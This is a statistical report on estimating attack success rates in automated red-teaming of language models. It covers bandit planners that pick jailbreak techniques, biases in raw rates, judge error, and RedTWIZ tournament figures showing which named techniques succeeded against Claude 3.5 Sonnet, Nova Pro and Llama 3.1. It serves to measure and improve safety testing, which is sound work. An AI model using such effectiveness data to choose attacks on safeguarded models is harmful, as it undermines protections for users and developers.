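# Estimating true attack success rates when red-team attacks are chosen adaptively

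## What an attack success rate measures and how planners choose attacks

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For AI models, this mostly involves sending requests designed to draw out behaviour that the developer has tried to prevent, then recording which ones succeed. Testers at first did this by hand, but software now does much of the work. Developers and researchers often summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. They use it to compare models, check whether a fix helped and rank attack methods.

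Automated campaigns rarely use all attack methods equally. A program tracks which methods have worked so far and uses those methods more often. This makes sense when the aim is to find failures, but it makes success rates harder to estimate from the log, because early results partly determined which attacks were run later.

In this report, the target is the AI system under test. A goal is one harmful request or task that an attack tries to make the target carry out, and a technique is one reusable method of attack. An attempt is one use of one technique on one goal. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and a planner is the rule that chooses the next technique. Statisticians call the planner's task the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, and they call each technique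 an arm.

Suppose a planner has three techniques, A, B and C, and four goals. It works down the list of goals three times and picks one technique for each attempt. This invented log shows the judge's scores:

| Goal | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, success | B, success | A, success |
| 2 | B, failure | A, failure | C, failure |
| 3 | C, failure | A, success | B, failure |
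| 4 | A, failure | B, failure | A, failure |

A succeeded in three of its six attempts, B in one of four and C in neither of its two. Their raw success rates (successes divided by attempts, with no correction) are 50%, 25% and 0%. The whole log has four successes in twelve attempts, or 33%. Averaging the three raw rates with equal weight gives 25%. Counting goals instead of attempts gives 50%, because two of the four goals had at least one successful attempt. A tester could publish any of these figures as "the attack success rate" without making an arithmetic error.

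### The threat model behind a rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the problem with a medical example. Suppose 65% of the patients in a trial survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. These rates accurately describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment works better also covers patients outside it. For that claim, the observed rates serve as estimates of two quantities in a wider population, called estimands. The two estimands must also match. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid however many patients took part, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that comparisons of attack success rates commonly have this flaw.

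A probabilistic threat model, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$, defines the estimand. The success criteria $s$ return 1 when a response to a goal really is the undesirable behaviour and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ specifies which goals count and how much weight each gets. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover everything else that governs the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The probability that an attack succeeds has no definite value until a tester has specified all three.

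Red teams have no direct access to $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$. They use a finite list of goals in place of the distribution, and the list can be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten "political activities" prompts from one large comparison of attack methods, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category on two OpenAI models. They judged that complying would clearly have broken the provider's policy for one prompt, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

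The judge, in turn, stands in for $s$, and its mistakes have a simple arithmetic. Write $\alpha$ for the true success probability, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR for the share of real failures that it marks as successes by mistake. If those error rates are the same for all responses, the recorded rate is on average

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

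In an example from the same paper, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge records 60% for one and 46% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. Judge errors distort the measured rates of weak techniques most, relative to their true rates. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, a technique with a true rate of 40% has a measured rate of 42%, while one with a true rate of 10% has a measured rate of 18%.

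Errors of this size are common. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated red-teaming system built for an Amazon competition. The judge chosen to detect malicious code caught 75% of the true cases in the test data. Error rates can also differ between attack techniques, since some provoke garbled answers that judges misclassify as compliance. Correcting for the planner's choices does not remove these errors. At best, it recovers the rate that the same judge would have recorded if the planner had not steered the selection of attacks.

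The definition should also specify the planner. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four, for instance by switching planners, shifts the rate even though the model is the same.

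### Five estimands

To see how far apart the candidates can lie, it helps to know the truth, which only an invented example allows. Let half the goals in $\mathcal{D}$ be easier and half harder, and let the three techniques have these true chances of success on one attempt:

| Technique | Easier goals | Harder goals | Average over goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
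| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose also that a planner ran a campaign of 100 attempts on this target, each with a goal drawn at random, and used A 70 times, B 20 times and C 10 times. Let $N_k$ be the number of attempts with technique $k$, and $T$ the total number of attempts. Five estimands then follow from the same table.

| Estimand | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| A technique's rate | $p_k$ = chance that technique $k$ succeeds on a goal drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ | 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 |
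| Overall rate under a reference mix | $\mu_w = \sum_k w_k p_k$, with weights $w_k$ fixed in advance | 0.267 with equal weights |
| Rate the planner achieved | $\mu_{\text{plan}} = \sum_k (N_k/T)\,p_k$ | 0.35 |
| Success within $K$ attempts | $q_K$ = chance that at least one of up to $K$ attempts on a goal succeeds | 0.586 with A, B and C once each |
| The best technique's rate | $p_{\max} = \max_k p_k$ | 0.40 |

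The rate $p_k$ is the basic unit, and it depends on the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If harder goals made up 80% of $\mathcal{D}$ instead of half, A's rate would drop from 0.40 to 0.28 and B's from 0.30 to 0.18, even with the same target. A log can be used to estimate $p_k$ only if the goals each technique was tried on resemble $\mathcal{D}$, and that condition fails when the planner also picks the goals. Horal and colleagues gave their system a second planner to pick goals. Under one selection rule, it used 24.2% of its conversations on one of ten goal categories, compared with 10.3% under an even rotation.

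The reference mix is a set of weights over techniques and goals that combines the technique rates into one overall figure. Its advantage is that the tester chooses it before seeing any results. Equal weights are the obvious default, but a tester who knows how often real attackers use each technique could use those frequencies instead. Either way, $\mu_w$ is a property of the target, so two teams with different planners can estimate the same value.

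They cannot do so with $\mu_{\text{plan}}$. In the example it exceeds $\mu_w$ by eight points only because the planner favoured A, and a better planner would have moved it closer to 0.40. It is also the only estimand that the log's overall raw rate estimates without adjustment. Each attempt succeeds with the true probability of whichever technique the planner chose, so in a campaign of fixed length the errors average out to zero. The usual mistake is to present this overall rate, which is a sound measure of the target and planner together, as a property of the target alone.

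Success within $K$ attempts depends on how difficulty varies across goals. On an easier goal, A, B and C all fail with probability $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.82. On a harder goal that probability is 0.352, and the average is 0.586. Applying the same formula to the average rates gives $1 - 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.622$, which is too high because failures cluster on the harder goals. The estimand also depends on which attacks are used, not only on $K$. Three attempts with A on every goal would have an average success probability of 0.712.

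Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They varied how randomly two Llama 2 chat models sampled their words. The chance of success on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. Success within 49 attempts climbed as sampling became more random, because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one. They also re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per goal to choose from, while the other had one. Even a goal with a 1% chance of success per attempt would be achieved at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the two scores cannot show which method is better.

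The ranking of planners can reverse depending on whether they get one attempt or several. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) compared two rules for choosing among ten attack techniques against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Epsilon-greedy led UCB by 36.6% to 29.8% on a single attempt, but UCB led by 93.3% to 85.6% within ten attempts. The test set held about 104 goals, so these gaps amount to seven or eight goals each. The first gap is about one standard error and the second a little under two, so the reversal is only suggestive.

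Published figures often leave the unit unclear, such as whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. That is 1.2% of prompts. The rate per response can't be calculated from the card, though it matters more for estimating how often users will see such an answer.

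The best technique's rate, $p_{\max}$, is A's rate in the table. In practice, the tester doesn't know beforehand that A is the best and has to choose from noisy raw rates, the highest of which tends to be high partly by luck.

### Four rules for choosing the next technique

A planner that always chose the technique with the highest raw success rate could get stuck on a poor one. In an example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), the worst of three options succeeds on its first couple of tries, the untested options are estimated to have no better than a 50% chance of success, and the planner keeps choosing the worst option. Practical rules therefore set aside some attempts for exploration. The standard measure of their efficiency is regret, the expected number of successes lost by not using the best technique throughout. In the 100-attempt campaign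 above, using only A would have produced 40 successes on average and the planner's allocation 35, so the regret is five.

Horal and colleagues tried four selection rules in their system, and these cover most of what red-teaming planners do. All four can be applied to the twelve-attempt log from the start of this section, where A succeeded in three of six attempts, B in one of four and C in neither of its two.

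Round-robin takes the techniques in a fixed order and ignores the scores. The last attempt in the log used A, so B comes next.

Epsilon-greedy usually picks the technique with the highest raw rate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the random pick can be any of the three techniques, A has probability $0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933$, while B and C have 0.033 each. Russo and colleagues draw the random pick from all the options, whereas Horal and colleagues write of a random alternative. If the alternatives exclude the current leader, the probabilities become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05.

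UCB1, short for upper confidence bound, comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. After one try of each technique, it always takes the one with the largest value of

$$\hat{p}_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N_k}},$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ is the raw success rate and $n$ the number of attempts so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, large for techniques with few attempts. With $n = 12$ the totals are $0.50 + 0.91 = 1.41$ for A, $0.25 + 1.11 = 1.36$ for B and $0 + 1.58 = 1.58$ for C. UCB1 picks C, the technique that has never worked, because two failures say so little about it.

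Many systems scale the bonus by a constant $c$, writing it as $c\sqrt{\ln n / N_k}$. Ziakas and colleagues use $c = \sqrt{2}$, which is exactly UCB1, and Horal and colleagues use $c = 2$. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which describes an automated test tool for models that handle images and text, defaults to $c = 1$ and uses $\ln(n + 1)$ instead of $\ln n$. With these settings and the same counts, A scores about 1.15 and C about 1.13, so the planner picks A. An analyst therefore needs to know more than that a planner "used UCB" to work out which attack it would have chosen.

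Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each technique's unknown rate. The usual starting point is the Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second, so the logged results give Beta(4,4) for A, Beta(2,4) for B and Beta(1,3) for C. The planner draws one random value from each distribution and picks the technique with the highest. If the draws were 0.42 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.12 for C, it would pick B. A has the highest draw with probability 0.66, B with 0.21 and C with 0.13. As Russo and colleagues note, these are also the probabilities that each technique is the best, given the starting assumptions and the results so far.

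| Rule | Next technique | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | random, usually A | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| UCB1 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | random | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The last three columns hold selection probabilities. A technique's selection probability, also called its propensity, is the chance that the planner picks it next, given everything seen so far. It changes as results come in. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling choose at random, so every technique has some chance of being picked at each step, however small. With round-robin and UCB1, the log and the rule determine the next pick (ties aside), so the probabilities are all zeros and ones. Estimators that divide by the selection probability need it to be above zero for every technique under study, and UCB1 fails that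 condition at every step.

A rule with low regret also collects little data on the weaker techniques. Auer and colleagues prove that under UCB1 the expected number of attempts with any inferior technique grows no faster than the logarithm of the campaign's length, and earlier work by Lai and Robbins showed that a good rule cannot do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. Epsilon-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$ has much higher regret, which grows in proportion to the campaign's length, because it keeps wasting the same share of attempts on inferior techniques. Those attempts are useful for measurement, since each of $K$ techniques keeps a selection probability of at least $\varepsilon/K$ to the end, provided that the random pick covers them all.

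### Bias, variance and coverage

Statisticians assess an estimator by imagining many repetitions of the process that produced the estimate. Here, each repetition is a whole campaign, run from scratch with the same target, goal distribution and planner but new random draws. Each run yields an estimate of A's true rate. Bias is the average of those estimates minus the true rate, so if the true rate is 0.40 and the estimates average 0.37, the bias is −0.03. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. A method that removes bias may increase variance so much that any single campaign's estimate is of little use.

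*Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as how often confidence intervals contain the true value across repeated datasets. With a method for computing 95% intervals, about 950 of the thousand campaigns should produce an interval that includes 0.40. If too few do, the stated 95% confidence is too high.

If each technique gets a fixed number of attempts and outcomes are independent, the raw success rate is unbiased, and textbook confidence intervals have close to their nominal coverage unless samples are small or rates are extreme. Neither property is guaranteed when a planner chooses attacks adaptively. Raw rates then tend to fall below the true rates, because the planner makes few further attempts with a technique that had an unlucky start, so its low rate is rarely corrected. According to *Assumption-lean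 weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (2025), averages and weighted estimates may also no longer follow the normal distribution that textbook intervals assume.

Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as a single trial, however many attempts it contains, because an expert who shapes each probe using the result of the last one does not produce independent observations. This rule is sound for such an expert but too strict for a planner that only chooses among fixed techniques. Past results influence which technique the planner chooses next, but once it has chosen, the attempt succeeds at that technique's own rate, independently of earlier results. A hundred such attempts therefore provide far more information than one trial, if the analysis accounts for how the planner chose.

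Existing research gives less guidance on this than its volume suggests. Song and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of inference after adaptive allocation, nearly all from clinical trials. Of the 32 studies for which statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was relevant, 26 measured it. Only eight of 35 measured bias, and five of 12 measured coverage. Trial statisticians mostly want to know whether one treatment works better than another, whereas a red team that publishes a rate needs that rate to be accurate.

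Coverage can fall further when the planner abandons techniques faster. A simulation in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) varied the lower bound on the selection probabilities. When the bound at step $t$ was $1/t^{0.3}$, which is still about 0.13 after a thousand steps, the intervals contained the truth 94.9% of the time. When it was $1/t^{0.9}$, or about 0.002 after a thousand steps, coverage fell to 75.4%, even though the intervals were nearly three times as wide on average.

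## Seven techniques, four planners: why raw success rates mislead

RedTWIZ offers an unusually direct comparison of planners because it ran the same seven techniques under round-robin, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, UCB with $c = 2$ and Thompson sampling. Horal and colleagues needed to choose a planner for the tournaments of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, where attacking teams had a limited number of conversations with each target. Each campaign began with a probing stage of 200 round-robin attempts, followed by 200 attempts that the planner allocated. Each attempt was a conversation of several turns, which the team's judge models scored as a success or a failure.

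The table covers the second 200 attempts against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The technique names are Horal and colleagues' own. The last row, which they do not report, is the unweighted average of the seven raw rates.

| Technique | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Coding Exploit | 16 of 29 (55%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | no attempts |
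| Security Events Exploit | 23 of 29 (79%) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 30 of 35 (86%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Code Completion | 24 of 28 (86%) | 126 of 147 (86%) | 51 of 57 (89%) | 105 of 121 (87%) |
| Code Translation | 27 of 29 (93%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| RedTreez | 25 of 28 (89%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | no attempts |
| Red-DAT | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 30 of 36 (83%) | 22 of 27 (81%) |
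| MRT-Ferret | 25 of 28 (89%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 20 of 27 (74%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| All attempts | 164 of 200 (82%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Equal weight per technique | 82.1% | 82.4% | 82.1% | unknown |

Horal and colleagues report 156 successes for round-robin, or 78%, but their counts for the seven techniques sum to 164, or 82%, which is the total used here. The percentage they report for each technique matches its count, so the mistake is probably in the total. This affects their conclusion that every planner that learns from results clearly beats round-robin. The three adaptive planners lead by six or seven points if round-robin scored 78%, but by only two or three if it scored 82%, and the standard error of the difference between two such campaigns is nearly four points. On this target, the data give little evidence that adaptive planning found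 more failures.

### The mix of techniques

Epsilon-greedy and UCB had higher total success rates (85% and 84%) than round-robin (82%) because of how they divided their attempts. Epsilon-greedy used 147 of its 200 attempts on Code Completion, which worked 86% of the time, and UCB made only four attempts with Utility Coding Exploit, the weakest technique under round-robin. The equal-weight row shows no sign that the target was weaker in the epsilon-greedy campaign than in the round-robin one, although the totals alone could suggest that it was.

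The three equal-weight figures are closer together than their sampling error would lead us to expect. Their approximate standard errors are 2.6 points for round-robin, 4.0 for UCB and 4.5 for epsilon-greedy, so a rerun could easily separate them by several points. The errors are larger for the adaptive planners because a technique with only four or six attempts still counts for a seventh of the average. Reweighting removes the effect of the planner's mix of techniques from the estimate but increases its variance.

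Reweighting fails altogether for Thompson sampling because the planner never used two of the techniques. The raw rates of the other five average 84%. If both missing techniques always failed, the average over all seven would be 60%, and if both always succeeded, it would be 89%. The 200 attempts provide no data to narrow that range. One of the skipped techniques, RedTreez, succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts under round-robin, so the planner did not skip only weak techniques. Bad luck in the probing stage would explain the omission, but Horal and colleagues tabulate only the second stage. The probing results would have been more useful for measurement, since they cover every technique about equally and the planner had no influence on them.

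The mix matters far more when techniques differ widely in strength. These are the overall rates by planner on all three targets, with the round-robin figure for Llama corrected:

| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82% | 85% | 84% | 84% |

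On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the raw success rate ranged from 29% to 70.5% across planners, with the same techniques and judges. Most of that range comes from RedTreez. Thompson sampling used it for 198 of 200 attempts and succeeded in 140 of them, while UCB used it for 136 and succeeded in 100. RedTreez did slightly better under UCB (74% against 71%), and MRT-Ferret, the only other technique that Thompson sampling used, succeeded half the time under both. UCB's overall rate was still five points lower because it made 38 attempts with MRT-Ferret and 26 with techniques that Thompson sampling never used.

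The 29% is hard to reconcile with Horal and colleagues' separate tests of the seven techniques on this target. Those success rates average more than 40%, roughly what an even rotation should have produced. UCB gave four of the techniques a single attempt between them, which suggests that they did badly in the probing stage. The campaigns may have used different goals or settings from the separate tests. The cause is unclear without round-robin counts by technique for this target.

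An adaptive planner also distorts comparisons between targets. In the second tournament, UCB chose a different mix of techniques for each of five anonymous models. The published overall success rates were 47.5% against Defender 3 and 23.5% against Defender 2. On Defender 3, UCB spent 127 of its 200 attempts on Code Translation, which succeeded 63% of the time. Three techniques had at least 30 attempts on both models, and their equally weighted average success rates were 35% on Defender 3 and 22% on Defender 2. Defender 3 still looks weaker, but the gap shrinks from 24 points to 13. Chouldechova and colleagues call such contrasts apples-to-oranges comparisons, and a planner can produce them even when both teams use the same list of techniques.

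### One log cannot show bias

A fixed mix solves the problem only if the raw rate of each technique is itself sound. Comparing the same technique's rates under different planners in the table seems to test this. Red-DAT succeeded in 4 of 7 attempts under epsilon-greedy and in 24 of 29 under round-robin, a gap of 26 points. Chance is enough to explain this gap, without any effect from the planner. The two campaigns together had 28 successes in 36 attempts. Randomly splitting those 36 results into groups of 7 and 29 would put four or fewer successes in the smaller group about one time in six. The table contains many such pairs, and in some the rate is higher under epsilon-greedy. MRT-Ferret, for example, succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts under epsilon-greedy and in 25 of 28 under round-robin.

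Bias is the average error over repeated campaigns, so a single campaign cannot reveal it. Measuring it requires simulating many campaigns or using an example small enough to work through every outcome.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with only three attempts. A planner tries each of two techniques once, then uses the one with the higher raw success rate for the third attempt. Suppose the techniques, X and Y, have true success rates of 0.2 and 0.3, and X gets the third attempt if their raw rates tie.

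| First two results | Probability | Third attempt | Average raw rate of X | Average raw rate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.56 | X | 0.10 | 0 |
| X fails, Y succeeds | 0.24 | Y | 0 | 0.65 |
| X succeeds, Y fails | 0.14 | X | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both succeed | 0.06 | X | 0.60 | 1 |
| Average over all campaigns | | | 0.176 | 0.216 |

Each row averages over the possible results of the third attempt. When X fails and Y succeeds, for example, Y's second attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and leaves its raw rate at 1. Otherwise the rate drops to 0.5. The average is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. Weighting each row by its probability gives the averages in the bottom row, which are below the true rates by 0.024 for X and 0.084 for Y.

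The entire bias comes from the row where X fails and Y succeeds. Y gets a second attempt only in that row. Without it, Y's raw rate there would be 1 and its average over all campaigns would be exactly 0.3. The extra attempt lowers the 1 to 0.65, which reduces the overall average by $0.24 \times 0.35 = 0.084$. X gets a second attempt in every row except that one. A second attempt there would have raised X's average in that row from 0 to 0.10, so missing it lowers the overall average by $0.24 \times 0.10 = 0.024$. Both averages are too low because a lucky start leads to more attempts, which tend to pull the raw rate back down, while an unlucky start leads to no further attempts that could raise it.

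For any true rates $p_X$ and $p_Y$, Nie and colleagues give the two biases as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_X(1-p_X)\,p_Y \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac{1}{2}\,p_Y(1-p_Y)(1-p_X).$$

The better technique can have the larger bias, as Y does here. The estimated difference between the techniques averages only 0.04, while the true difference is 0.10, so a tester gets a worse estimate of how much better Y is than of either technique's success rate.

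Nie and colleagues prove that, with any number of techniques and any number of attempts fixed in advance, no technique's raw rate is too high on average if the planner meets two conditions. The first, which they call Exploit, is that a planner that would pick a technique at some raw rate would also pick it at a higher one, all else being equal. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the planner passes over a technique, that technique's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy selection, epsilon-greedy, UCB and the common forms of Thompson sampling meet both. A raw rate is then unbiased only if the technique's own results do not affect how often the planner uses it, which is always true of round-robin.

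The theorem is about averages, and individual campaigns vary widely around them. In one simulation, Nie and colleagues ran 10,000 campaigns of 100 attempts under each of four planners, with five options and normally distributed results instead of successes and failures. At least three of the five sample means were below their true values in 59% to 74% of campaigns, depending on the planner. If each mean were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the figure would be 50%. All five were too low in only 5% to 8% of campaigns. A tester with one log should expect some of the raw rates in it to be too high, but cannot tell which ones.

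### A formula for the bias

The size of the bias depends on how strongly a technique's raw rate varies with its number of attempts. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derived this relation for trials with a fixed number of patients and yes-or-no outcomes. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, extended it to other kinds of outcome and to campaigns whose length depends on the results.

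Let $N$ be the number of attempts with one technique, $S$ the number that succeed, $p$ the technique's true success rate, and $\hat{p} = S/N$ its raw success rate. We assume $N \geq 1$ so that $\hat{p}$ is defined.

1. The planner chooses a technique before it sees the result, so each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ whatever led to the choice. Summing over attempts gives $E[S] = p\,E[N]$, where $E$ denotes the average over repeated campaigns.
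2. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since $\hat{p}N = S$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{p}, N) = E[S] - E[\hat{p}]\,E[N] = \bigl(p - E[\hat{p}]\bigr)E[N].$$

3. Dividing by $E[N]$ and changing the sign gives

$$\text{bias} = E[\hat{p}] - p = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{p}, N)}{E[N]}.$$

The three-attempt example confirms this. Y averages 1.24 attempts and 0.372 successes, so the covariance is $0.372 - 0.216 \times 1.24 = 0.104$. Dividing by 1.24 gives 0.084, which is the bias found above with its sign reversed.

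The first step also shows how a team can recover the correct rate in practice. If the team repeats the whole campaign many times, it can divide its total successes with Y by its total attempts with Y, which gives $0.372/1.24 = 0.3$. Averaging the campaigns' raw rates would give 0.216, because a campaign that abandoned Y after one failure counts as much as any other in that average but adds only one attempt to the pooled total.

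Whether the bias matters depends on the planner. Bowden and Trippa simulated a design that chooses between two treatments by drawing a ball from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment, a success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other. With 25 patients, the bias was small and always negative. It was larger for the worse treatment and grew with the difference between the two treatments.

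Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the bias under UCB in long campaigns. They measure each error in units of its standard error. If the planner's bonus is $f/\sqrt{N}$ and one result has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error is about $-\sigma/f$ standard errors for an inferior technique and $-(1 - 1/m)\,\sigma/f$ for each of $m$ techniques tied for best. The bias is much smaller for a sole best technique, because the planner eventually uses it for nearly every attempt, regardless of its early results. A larger bonus increases exploration and reduces bias, but also increases regret.

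For RedTWIZ, with $c = 2$ and 400 total attempts, $f = 2\sqrt{\ln 400} \approx 4.9$. The standard deviation of a success-or-failure result is at most 0.5, so the average error is at most about a tenth of a standard error. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long campaigns, but it suggests that under UCB, the mix of techniques distorted the overall rates far more than bias distorted the rates of individual techniques.

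Longer campaigns reduce the bias only modestly. Under UCB1, where $f = \sqrt{2\ln T}$, going from 200 attempts to a million reduces it by less than 40% when measured in standard errors. The absolute error shrinks faster for techniques that keep receiving attempts. According to *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (2025), a clearly inferior technique's bias falls in proportion to $1/\log T$, while a clear winner's falls at least as fast as $(\log T)/T$.

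Greedy selection is much worse, because it may never return to a technique after a bad start. In a two-option simulation by Nie and colleagues, where results had a standard deviation of 1, the greedy planner's bias was −0.29 after eight attempts and still −0.20 after 1,000. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) constructs an extreme case in which a planner tries one option once, drops it for good if the result is unusually high or low, and otherwise uses it for the rest of the campaign. The average number of attempts with that option grows without limit, but in a fixed share of campaigns its sample mean stays at that single extreme result. A raw rate converges to the true rate only if the number of attempts keeps growing in practically every campaign, not just on average.

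An initial stage of equal allocation, like RedTWIZ's 200 probing attempts, limits the bias from adaptive selection. In the simulated clinical trials of *A burn-in(g) question*, a longer initial stage reduced the bias in the estimated difference between two treatments. The bias tended to increase when the trial got longer but the initial stage didn't, so a team that doubles its budget has reason to lengthen the probing stage too.

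Nie and colleagues tested two remedies for the bias. The simpler one is to run each chosen technique twice, give the planner one result and keep the other for estimation. The mean of the held-back results is unbiased under any planner, but it uses only half the results. Its mean squared error was 1% to 35% higher than that of the ordinary sample mean in simulated campaigns of 8 to 40 attempts, but 5% to 10% lower in greedy campaigns of 1,000 attempts. The other remedy estimates the true means by computing how likely the planner's sequence of choices would be under different values. It removed 82% to 98% of the bias in short campaigns and usually reduced the mean squared error considerably. The team must know the exact selection rule and add random noise to the planner's choices during the campaign. Neither remedy can correct estimates from an existing log. If the planner already chose at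 random and the log includes its selection probabilities, inverse-probability weighting can correct the estimates afterwards.

### When raw rates come out too high

So far the campaign has had a fixed length and the tester has decided in advance which technique to study. Shin and colleagues also consider campaigns in which the results determine when to stop or which technique to report. They call sampling optimistic if raising one of a technique's results, with everything else unchanged, makes the planner use that technique more often. Stopping is optimistic if the same change makes the campaign end sooner, and choosing is optimistic if it makes the tester more likely to report that technique. Optimistic sampling pushes the raw success rate down, while optimistic stopping and choosing push it up.

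In a technique's raw rate, each result has a weight of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts with that technique. Under optimistic sampling, a success leads to more attempts, which increase $N$ and reduce the weight of that success, while a failure leads to fewer attempts and so keeps more of its weight. Stopping has the opposite effect because a success can end the campaign while $N$ is still small, whereas a failure lets the campaign continue and loses weight as $N$ grows. With optimistic choosing, a technique enters the report mainly in the campaigns where it was lucky, so the average leaves out its unlucky campaigns.

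A single stopping rule can bias the estimated success rates of two techniques in opposite directions. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that alternates between two options and stops as soon as the first leads the second by a set margin, or after 200 draws. The first option's sample mean was too high on average and the second's too low, even though both got the same amount of data. A red team that stops once a new technique has clearly beaten an old one will therefore tend to overstate the improvement.

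Most real campaigns combine several of these effects, so the direction of the net bias depends on the details. Shin and colleagues study the net bias for lil'UCB, a version of UCB designed to identify the best option. It stops when one option has received far more draws than all the others together, and it reports that option. Adaptive sampling biases the reported mean downward, while the stopping rule and the choice of option bias it upward. They prove that the net bias is never negative, for any number of options and any distribution of results, and it was positive in every setting they simulated. Nie and colleagues had used the same algorithm to illustrate negative bias, but with a fixed number of draws and options chosen in advance.

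This is why Shin and colleagues call the earlier paper's title misleading. A practitioner who reads that adaptively collected data have negative bias may assume that raw rates are conservative, then find that the option performs worse in use than the log suggested. The criticism is fair to the title but not to the whole paper, whose theorem is correct for the case it covers. Nie and colleagues themselves point out that whichever option looks best in a given campaign probably has a sample mean above its true value. For a red team, a rate that is too low makes the target look safer than it is, while one that is too high can send developers after the wrong technique.

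RedTWIZ fixed the budget at 200 attempts, which rules out stopping bias. Choosing bias depends on how a reader picks a result from the table. Under Thompson sampling, Code Completion succeeded in 105 of 121 attempts, or 87%. For a reader who had decided beforehand to look up that result, the rate is, if anything, too low on average. If the reader instead picked Code Completion because the planner used it most, that choice also pushes the rate up, and which effect is larger cannot be determined from the counts.

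## Correcting success rates when selection probabilities are known

When a planner chooses techniques at random, an analyst can correct for its choices after the campaign. Suppose the planner had a one-in-ten chance of picking a technique on some attempt, picked it, and the attack succeeded. If the campaign were rerun many times from just before that choice, about nine in ten reruns would have no result for the technique on that attempt. Inverse-probability weighting (IPW) compensates by counting the observed success as ten.

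Let $A_t$ be the technique used on attempt $t$, let $Y_t$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $e_t(k)$ be the selection probability of technique $k$ on that attempt. The IPW estimate of the technique's true rate $p_k$ is

$$\hat{p}_k^{\,\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t=k\}}{e_t(k)}\,Y_t,$$

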